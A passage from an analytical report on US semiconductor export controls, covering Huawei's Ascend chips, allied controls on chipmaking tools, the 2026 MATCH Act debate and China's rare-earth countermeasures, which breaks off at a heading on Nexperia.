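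BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. It also told contract chipmakers to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless there was evidence otherwise. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but the US government does not appear to have announced one. If TSMC escapes a penalty, it may be another company too important to punish, since its factories make most American AI chips. BIS may also be unable to prove what TSMC knew.

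### The phone of 2023

In August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a new HiSilicon processor. TechInsights found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the processor using 7-nanometre technology, a generation that TSMC had brought into volume production in 2018. The phone sold well in China and helped restore Huawei's consumer business.

The phone showed that Huawei could get a modern processor without TSMC. But the processor was made with a less advanced process than the 5-nanometre one used for Huawei's last TSMC processor, three years earlier in 2020. Many commentators still took the phone as proof that the rule had failed.

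SMIC had also been working on the process before the 2020 rule made Huawei need it. It told investors in 2020 that development was well advanced, and TechInsights found that SMIC had been shipping simple 7-nanometre chips for bitcoin mining since 2021. Huawei's orders and engineers probably helped SMIC make more complicated chips in volume.

### Ascend processors

Huawei launched its first Ascend 910, an AI processor made by TSMC, in 2019, before the chip rule. Later versions have had many more buyers because the United States has restricted sales of the best Nvidia chips to China since 2022.

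Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s, a Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's equals about 23 million. Huawei will therefore supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of the estimate's range. This comparison uses the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei does worse in practice because its software is less mature.

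Many of the Ascend chips sold so far also relied heavily on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, combines two dies, and a teardown found dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of these chips by March 2026, which would have required about 1.8 million dies. If CSIS's figure is right, TSMC could have made most of those dies.

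Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much computing power these chips provide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use and how many chips they could hold. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were operating there, equal to about 81,000 H100s, though the total could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000. The central estimate makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but with only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The highest estimate would raise that to about 12 percent.

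The newest generation, the Ascend 950, depends much more on Chinese suppliers. SMIC is expected to make most of the dies, and Huawei has shrunk them from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC's process leaves too many defects in large ones. The 950's specified computing performance is about half that of an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the 910C. The two figures use different kinds of arithmetic, and the 950 handles some of the calculations for running AI models more efficiently. But Huawei seems to have given up some computing performance when it lost access to TSMC's dies.

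The 950 is nevertheless useful. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours the system typically began to answer within 0.3 seconds and produced about 138 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each request. Answers came faster because DeepSeek had already stored the results of processing most of the input. These figures are for running a finished model, which is easier on weak chips than training a new one. DeepSeek's published code also supports Nvidia's chips.

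Memory now limits Huawei more than dies do. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly, and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies made that year, it would reach about 11 percent.

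### Did the rule create a competitor or hold one back?

Those who think the controls backfired compare the present with a world in which Chinese companies could still buy what they wanted from abroad. In that world, Huawei would have kept ordering from TSMC, Chinese AI companies would have bought Nvidia's chips, and SMIC would have lacked the customers and the urgency to improve so quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes Ascend as a product of US export controls and of a home market where buyers are increasingly told to buy Chinese chips.

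There is good evidence for part of this. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Most would therefore probably not have chosen Ascend in an open market. But Beijing has discouraged companies from buying American chips, and it was promoting Chinese ones long before 2019. The United States gave Beijing another reason to do so in 2018, when it briefly cut off ZTE, a smaller Chinese telecoms company, and nearly bankrupted it. Without the Huawei rule, China would still have tried to replace foreign chips, though perhaps more slowly.

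Supporters of this view also say that Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking many together. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system. Electricity is abundant in China, so power consumption is less of an obstacle there. The approach works for a single system, but it is a poor way to overcome a chip shortage because it uses five times as many chips.

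Those who think the rule held Huawei back compare its position now with where it would be if it could still use the best foreign factories. In 2020 Huawei was designing phone processors for TSMC's newest process, and without the rule it would presumably be doing the same with AI processors now. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's latest chips. US controls on chipmaking tools also help keep SMIC behind, so the Huawei rule is not the only cause of the gap.

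The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a third comparison, calculating that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is a strong argument that chips are scarce in China, but it does not show whether Chinese production would be higher or lower without the 2020 rule.

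The first two views are more compatible than they seem, because the rule probably made Huawei's products worse and SMIC's factories better than they would otherwise have been. So far, the harm to Huawei's products has affected the supply of AI computing power much more than the improvement in SMIC's factories has. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad, so it is not yet taking many foreign customers from Nvidia.

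The balance could change after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of computing circuits, which would let it fit more transistors into a chip without a better SMIC process. The first Ascend chip of this kind is due in 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have stacked chips two years earlier. But Huawei can weaken American leverage without overtaking Nvidia. The threat of 2020 worked because Huawei could get its best chips only from factories that needed American machines, and each chip it can get from SMIC makes a repeat of that threat less effective.

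## Chips and chipmaking tools since 2022: bargaining with the Netherlands and Japan

SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that took over Huawei's orders from TSMC, depends on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Since 2022, the United States has tried to stop SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers from buying more of the most advanced ones. It could order American toolmakers to stop selling, but Dutch and Japanese companies answered to their own governments. The United States has tried persuading those governments to restrict sales too, and exempting their countries from its own rules. In 2026, members of Congress proposed giving the two governments a deadline to impose restrictions.

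### The October 2022 rules

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued rules that covered all of China rather than a single company. Its stated aim was to keep advanced chips and supercomputers from strengthening China's armed forces. The rules included three new versions of the foreign direct product rule.

The advanced computing version covers powerful AI chips, such as the Taiwanese processor in the earlier example. At first, it covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were still powerful but exchanged data more slowly. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on data exchange. The main test became a chip's total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's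 H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (1,980 × 8), above the limit of 4,800.

The supercomputer version depends on how the buyer will use the goods, so it can cover ordinary chips. A Korean company needs an American licence if it knows that its memory chips will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 million billion high-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the size of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. The third version applied similar limits to 28 Chinese organisations, whatever they planned to build.

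The rules also required a licence for American tools bound for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. American citizens and permanent residents now needed a licence to help such factories, even if they worked for a foreign company. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Its Dutch engineers could continue because BIS had not written a foreign direct product rule for tools.

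### Why toolmakers were harder to control

Five companies make most of the world's chipmaking tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in machines that etch silicon and coat it with thin films, so it could take over sales that the American companies gave up.

ASML presented a different problem because the United States had no comparable lithography machines of its own to withhold. These machines project the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its only rival in immersion machines, the next-best type, is Nikon of Japan.

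The United States had a legal basis for controlling ASML's exports. The light sources in many of ASML's machines come from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, and nearly every modern chipmaking tool contains chips made with American equipment. But the Dutch and Japanese governments insisted on making their own decisions about exports, whereas Taiwan's government had not resisted when the United States told TSMC to stop supplying Huawei.

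The United States also depends on ASML. Intel's factories and TSMC's plant in Arizona cannot make the most advanced chips without its machines. If BIS put ASML on the Entity List and cut off its American parts, American chip production would soon suffer. ASML could reasonably assume BIS would never do this, much as large Chinese banks can assume the Treasury will spare them.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

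The Dutch government had blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, after American lobbying. In late January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington on further controls but did not publish it.

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023. They required a licence to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment to anywhere except 42 friendly countries and territories, and did not name China. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and covered ASML's better immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and some tools that deposit thin films.

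An immersion machine has a film of water between its lens and the silicon, which lets it print finer lines. A factory without EUV can print even finer lines by splitting one layer of a chip into several patterns and printing them one after another. This takes longer and leaves more defects, but SMIC used this method to make the processor for Huawei's 2023 phone.

The allied controls were narrower than the American ones. Among other gaps, they left out two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can also make advanced chips if the factory prints enough separate patterns. In October 2023, the United States claimed control over shipments of these machines to advanced Chinese factories by setting their de minimis threshold at zero, so that any American part brought a machine under American rules.

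The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by requiring its own licence for the two models, so ASML now applied to The Hague rather than Washington. The American rule had pushed the Netherlands into controlling more machines, but the Dutch government could still approve sales that BIS might have refused. ASML continued to sell immersion machines to Chinese factories that made less advanced chips, and such factories can later use the same machines to make better ones.

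Servicing was a larger gap, because American companies had to stop maintaining tools at advanced Chinese factories while Dutch and Japanese companies could mostly continue. The allied rules also dealt mainly with complete machines, so Chinese toolmakers could still buy many foreign components for their own machines.

### Tool sales kept rising

The first column of figures below comes from SEMI, an industry association, and the other two from ASML's annual reports.

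| Year | Chipmaking equipment sold in China, all suppliers | ASML's revenue from China | China's share of ASML's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | €2.7 billion | 15% |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |

Total sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 75 percent in the two years after the October 2022 rules. This is weaker evidence that the rules failed than it seems, because much of the equipment was for older types of chips that the rules deliberately did not restrict, and China still could not buy any EUV machines. ASML's jump in sales in 2023 also included orders from earlier years that it had lacked the capacity to fill.

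But some of the increase was stockpiling, which the slow negotiations encouraged. Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls eleven months after. Chinese companies expected these controls and bought what they could before they took effect.

American toolmakers also did well in China in these years. In 2025, the House of Representatives' committee on China calculated that the five largest toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 39 percent of their combined sales. Applied Materials and Lam each earned more than a third of their revenue there. The American companies had lost business at the most advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron had not displaced them from the Chinese market as a whole.

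### The December 2024 rule and its exemptions

On 2 December 2024, BIS finally applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. One version covers listed advanced equipment bound for anywhere in China. Another covers a wider range of equipment if the buyer is one of certain Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including factories linked to SMIC and Huawei.

These versions cover a tool if it contains even one chip made with American technology or equipment. BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for such tools when they contain an American-made chip. Suppose a Korean company builds a machine for an advanced step in chipmaking, and a Taiwanese chip made with American equipment controls the machine's pumps. The Korean company needs a US licence to send the machine to China.

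BIS exempted 33 countries that had, or could be expected to adopt, suitable controls of their own. They included the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. BIS had taken the same approach with its partners over Russia in 2022. The exemption spared the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries whose companies mattered most, and the rule mainly affected smaller toolmakers and the factories that American companies run in South-East Asia.

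The exemption avoided an open quarrel, and in April 2025 the Dutch government tightened its rules again by requiring licences for more types of measuring and inspection equipment. The exemption also left most of the servicing gap open. In principle, BIS could have threatened to take a country off the list, but that would have revived the dispute the exemption was meant to avoid.

### Selling H200 chips to China

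In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. BIS changed its rules in January 2026 and now reviews applications case by case for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so it also scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit BIS set in 2023. Its memory moves about 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000 and still cannot be sold to China. Nvidia may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

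The testing also lets the government collect its 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the charge is an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them to the United States for testing, and the government charges the tariff when they arrive. On a chip worth $30,000, it would collect $7,500 before the chip went on to China.

This made it harder for the United States to ask other countries for sacrifices. For three years it had told the Dutch and Japanese governments that China's access to computing power was dangerous enough to justify large losses for their companies. Now an American company was selling China that computing power, and the US Treasury was taking a share. European governments had complained of a similar inconsistency in 1982, when the Reagan administration was selling grain to the Soviet Union while trying to stop them from supplying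 equipment for its pipeline.

Trump administration officials argued that Chinese companies that buy American chips remain dependent on American technology, whereas companies that buy tools can learn to do without it. On this view, selling chips freely while restricting tools tightly is consistent. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but under such a policy the sales go to an American company, Nvidia, while many of the losses fall on the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

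It is hard to tell how much the H200 decision changed allied behaviour. Dutch ministers have objected mainly on the ground that they have the right to decide their own exports, an argument they were making long before Nvidia received permission. The decision probably strengthened their case more than it changed their position.

### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives with five Republican and five Democratic co-sponsors. This first version would give officials from the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the tools and factories that needed controls. The list of tools would include any that China and other "countries of concern" could not make in high volume and to the standard of the market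 leader. It would have to include all immersion lithography machines, even the oldest.

The United States would then ask each country that makes such tools for two kinds of control. The first would stop sales of the listed tools to almost any buyer in China. The second would cut off particular factories from nearly all foreign equipment, parts and servicing. These would include the factories of Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker. A factory that made only simple chips would also be cut off if its owner had a research agreement or joint venture with one of these companies. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would mostly be exempt.

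On day 150, the officials would have to certify that every supplier country had adopted matching controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. They would also have to issue regulations extending American controls to companies from the listed countries. They could postpone this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed and an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls.

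The bill gives officials two ways to control foreign machines. The first is to claim jurisdiction over the machine itself through the foreign direct product rule and a de minimis threshold of zero. Officials could also presume that any chip inside the machine was made with American technology, instead of tracing its origin. The second is to restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components.

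Suppose ASML wants to sell an immersion machine to a factory in Shanghai. If American officials claimed jurisdiction over the machine, ASML would need an American licence and would not get one. If they restricted components instead, Cymer could not supply the light source for any machine bound for China, though it could still supply light sources for machines going to Intel and TSMC.

The component route would be easier to defend legally, because the light source is an American product. It is also a more believable threat than the Entity List, because it would stop ASML's sales to China without damaging American chip factories. But the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes light sources, so the United States would need Japan's cooperation to put lasting pressure on the Netherlands.

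If an ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own controls on that country's companies and return authority over them to the ally. It would have to restore its controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its rules.

### How the versions differ

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April with one other Republican and two Democrats, including the minority leader, Chuck Schumer. It has the same deadlines as the House bill but gives diplomacy more weight, describing an agreement backed by "positive incentives" as the best path. Before extending American controls to a country, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would seriously harm national security. In the House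 bill, the controls follow once a country misses the deadline.

The Senate bill also defines when China makes enough of a tool for controls to be pointless. Suppliers in China and other countries of concern would have to meet 75 percent of those countries' demand, with tools that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use. If Chinese companies made excellent cleaning machines, for example, the machines could still go on the list if the companies could supply only 60 percent of demand, but would normally stay off it if they could supply 80 percent. Immersion machines would be on the list regardless of how much of the demand Chinese companies could meet.

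Baumgartner softened the House bill within three weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he prepared for the Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April, gave allies 240 days instead of 150. It replaced automatic refusal of licences with a presumption of refusal, which allows exceptions. It also stopped naming Huawei and Hua Hong, although it would still cover their factories if they made advanced chips. It referred to categories in the export regulations that probably still cover immersion machines, instead of naming the machines.

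In June, he proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the longer deadline, required officials to consult allies about which tools and factories to list, and let them report to Congress in confidence. Confidential reports would make it easier for an allied government to comply without appearing to give in.

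| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licence applications | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| When US controls reach an ally's companies | If the ally misses the deadline | If officials certify that diplomacy has failed | If the ally misses the deadline |
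| Immersion machines | All, by name | All, by name | By export category |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took about 180 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about 220. Even though both had already agreed to act, they would have missed a 150-day deadline. The extra 90 days, for a total of 240, would have given both enough time. If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension.

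A law would also make the American threat more believable. BIS can already extend its rules to Dutch and Japanese tools, but it can decide that doing so isn't worth a dispute with allies. The House versions would remove most of that discretion. The Senate version would leave officials more of it, because they could delay certifying that diplomacy had failed, though they would miss a legal deadline by doing so.

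### The case for the Act and the objections

The sponsors argue mainly, in the findings of both original bills, that America's adversaries are exploiting gaps between American and allied controls. They also want a "level global playing field", which American toolmakers have been asking for. In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that foreign competitors could still sell and service equipment at advanced Chinese factories when American companies could not.

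The toolmakers' interests are more mixed than that complaint suggests. They would gain if the Act bound their rivals to rules they already follow, but it would also restrict some tools that they can still sell to China. For example, the first House bill named cryogenic etching equipment, which both Lam and Tokyo Electron make, but the April substitute did not. The substitute also includes a clause stating that the Act does not direct officials to adopt controls that allies do not match. This clause probably protects American companies from having to give up sales that their rivals could keep.

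The Netherlands has led the opposition. By late June, Dutch ministers had visited Washington twice about the bill. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart. In June, the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government hoped membership would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that more restrictions were unnecessary.

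It did not have that effect. In November, the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing its sovereignty and the economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It considered such reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma then told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026).

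The bill's text only partly supports that last warning. It would stop sales of immersion machines and cut off most of China's leading chipmakers. But ASML could probably still sell some of its simpler, non-immersion machines to other Chinese companies. The loss of servicing might do more lasting damage, because customers whose supplier has stopped servicing their machines have good reason to look for another supplier.

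The European Commission's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Commission has little direct power here, because EU members issue their own export licences. The blocking statute would be an obvious response, but it would put ASML in a difficult position because the company could not easily replace its American parts.

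Japan's government has been much quieter, although IO+ lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies the Act could affect. The government may prefer to negotiate in private because it depends on the United States for its defence. It also has reason to fear China's reaction. In 2024, press reports said that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it restricted chipmaking tools further, and that Toyota was worried about its supply of critical minerals.

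ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in 2024 that the American campaign had come to look more economic than strategic. The sponsors' wish for a level playing field partly supports his view, since the Act would protect American market shares as well as security. But the two aims are hard to separate, because backfilling undermines both.

### How much ASML could lose

Estimates of ASML's dependence on China range from a tenth of its revenue to almost half. They mostly measure different things.

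| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 49 percent | Share of machine sales, first half of 2024 |
| 41 percent | Share of machine sales, all of 2024 |
| 36 percent | Share of all revenue, including servicing, 2024 |
| 33 percent | Share of machine sales, 2025 |
| About 20 percent | Share of all revenue that ASML expected in 2026 |
| 10 percent | Cut in JP Morgan's forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue |

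China's share was unusually high in early 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling and chipmakers elsewhere were buying less. It has fallen since, largely because factories in other countries have ordered more machines for making AI chips. IO+'s figure of one-fifth matches the company's forecast for 2026.

In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of sales were at risk. This is consistent with the one-fifth figure, since ASML began 2026 expecting revenue of €34 billion to €39 billion, a fifth of which is about €7 billion to €8 billion, or $8 billion to $9 billion. The estimate therefore assumes that ASML would lose practically all its Chinese business.

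As a share, JP Morgan's cut is only half as large. Darroch reports that the bank expected Chinese demand for ASML's less advanced tools to disappear if the Act came into force. But China would probably have made up less than a fifth of ASML's sales by 2028 anyway, and the company could sell some of the machines elsewhere. The bank's figure is probably the better guide to ASML's lasting loss, and the $9 billion is probably the better guide to the most it could lose at first.

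The fall in China's share of ASML's revenue also lowers the threshold in the simple formula. If the threat were to cut off ASML's American parts, and with them all its other sales, ASML should have given up China in 2024 only if it put the chance of punishment above 56 percent (36/64). With China at one-fifth of revenue, the threshold is 25 percent (20/80). ASML can give up China more easily than it could two years ago, which may be one reason the Dutch government speaks more about sovereignty than about money.

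### A vote in December or a new start in 2027

By October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had completed another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Congress passes this bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not get a vote on their own.

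Support for tougher export controls grew in early December, amid a controversy over Nvidia and the possible smuggling of AI chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that he approved three bills, giving the last approval they needed. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Sales of H200s, which are a generation older, could continue.

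Support for these bills does not necessarily extend to the MATCH Act. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, said the Senate's defence bill also contained export controls from Ricketts and two other senators. Ricketts has worked on more than one such measure, and IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) does not identify the one in the defence bill.

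IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the Act too broad and thought it might miss the defence bill and slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the Act.

Missing the defence bill would delay the Act by more than a few weeks, because all unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027 and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The Act has supporters in both parties and could well return, but the delay would give Chinese factories more time to buy immersion machines and spare parts.

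Even then, the Commerce Department could impose much of the Act on the Netherlands and Japan without Congress, starting by removing them from the list of exempt countries it wrote in 2024.

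## The Affiliates Rule and China's rare-earth rules: retaliation in kind, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to thousands of companies not named on the list. Ten days later, China announced export rules modelled partly on American ones. The Chinese rules relied on the country's near-monopoly in refining rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which make magnets stronger or more resistant to heat. By 10 November, both governments had suspended their new rules.

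### The subsidiary loophole

Until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, an Entity List entry covered a company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed drone maker in Shenzhen could set up a new company in Malaysia, and American suppliers could sell to that company unless they knew the goods would go on to the parent. When BIS found such a company, it had to issue another rule to list it, and by then the parent might have set up another company. BIS described this problem in the Affiliates Rule itself, formally titled *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

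The rule took effect on 29 September. It applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together held at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. OFAC has long used the same test for the SDN list.

In an example from BIS, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns half of company D, the restrictions apply to D too, although A and B indirectly own only 25 percent of it (0.5 × 0.5). If B sold one percentage point of its stake, A and B would own 49 percent of C, and the restrictions would no longer apply to C or D. Exporters would still have to check both companies carefully, because BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign.

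When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. The foreign direct product rule also applies based on ownership. If B had the same footnote as Huawei, its 15 percent stake would bring C under the Huawei version of that rule, as long as A held another 35 percent.

The rule also required exporters to find out who owned each customer, when previously they could just search a list of names. They were liable for mistakes even if they had acted in good faith. An exporter that could not establish the ownership had to settle the question some other way or apply for a licence.

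WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on Chinese firms, estimated that the rule reached more than 20,000 Chinese entities, including some that have closed, compared with roughly 1,300 already listed. Kharon, a competitor, found thousands of affected subsidiaries worldwide, including hundreds in places such as the EU, Britain and Japan. Both firms profit when exporters worry about ownership. BIS expected the Entity List change to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year. The estimates are compatible, since many of the subsidiaries probably buy nothing American, and many exporters would drop a customer before applying for a licence they expected BIS to refuse. But they suggest that the number of companies covered is a poor guide to how much trade is affected.

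### Announcement 61

On 9 October, China's Ministry of Commerce issued new export controls. The most far-reaching was Announcement 61, which Georgetown University's CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). According to White & Case, it was the first time China had required foreign companies to get a licence for shipments between two other countries.

One clause works like the de minimis rule. It covers listed foreign-made goods if certain Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Suppose a German company sells a $1,000 electric motor to a factory in Mexico, and the motor's magnets contain $5 of dysprosium, a rare earth, from China. That is 0.5 percent of the motor's value, so the company needs a permit from Beijing, as it would if the magnets contained only $1 of dysprosium. Under the usual American threshold, US rules would apply only if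 the motor contained more than $250 of controlled American parts.

A second clause, which resembles the American foreign direct product rule, covers listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling. CSET's translation suggests that the goods must also contain Chinese rare earths, but in the Chinese text the words about Chinese origin seem to describe the technology. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) also treats the clause as a Chinese version of the American rule.

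| | American rules | Announcement 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value that triggers control | Usually more than 25 percent, with 10 percent for a few destinations and no minimum for some chipmaking tools | 0.1 percent |
| Content that counts | American parts that would need a licence for that destination | Listed Chinese rare earths |
| Technology that triggers control | Specified American technology or software, or a plant that depends on it | Chinese technology for producing rare earths and magnets |
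| Destinations | Named countries or organisations | Everywhere outside mainland China |
| Subsidiaries | At least 50 percent owned by listed companies, counted together | At least 50 percent owned by a listed parent |
| Exemptions for partner countries | Several versions of the FDPR | None |

China's rules therefore applied to more destinations than the American ones, but they covered far fewer products than, for example, the Huawei rule. Announcement 61 covered certain rare earths, magnets, the metal targets used to coat surfaces with thin films, and parts containing the magnets. It is unclear whether the announcement covered finished products. Its list stopped at "parts, components, and modules", but a declaration that sellers had to pass on to their customers also mentioned any item that could be used independently.

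The ministry would normally refuse permits for foreign armed forces and for companies on China's own control lists. It would decide case by case on goods for AI research with potential military uses and on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, close to the limit the United States had set for Chinese factories in 2022. The clauses on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but no company had to comply with them.

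The timing and the 50 percent clause suggest that China was answering the Affiliates Rule, though it must have prepared much of its response earlier. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that Announcement 61 was the first use of a power already in China's regulations on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*, China's stated reason was that foreign companies had been passing its rare earths on to military users.

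### Who needs the materials

China had already shown that restricting rare-earth exports could hurt foreign manufacturers. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Within weeks, some carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

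The October measures added five more elements. China then controlled exports of every rare earth except lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. Other announcements covered refining equipment, lithium batteries, graphite and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds.

Chipmakers were also exposed, because they use the metal targets that Announcement 61 covered, and the machines that position the silicon contain powerful magnets. Under the broader reading of the announcement, ASML would have needed Beijing's permission to ship a machine to TSMC.

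A shortage of a few dollars' worth of dysprosium can delay production of a $40,000 car, so the rare-earth trade gives China more leverage than its small value suggests. The American parts in a Dutch lithography machine also give the United States leverage out of proportion to their value.

### Nexperia

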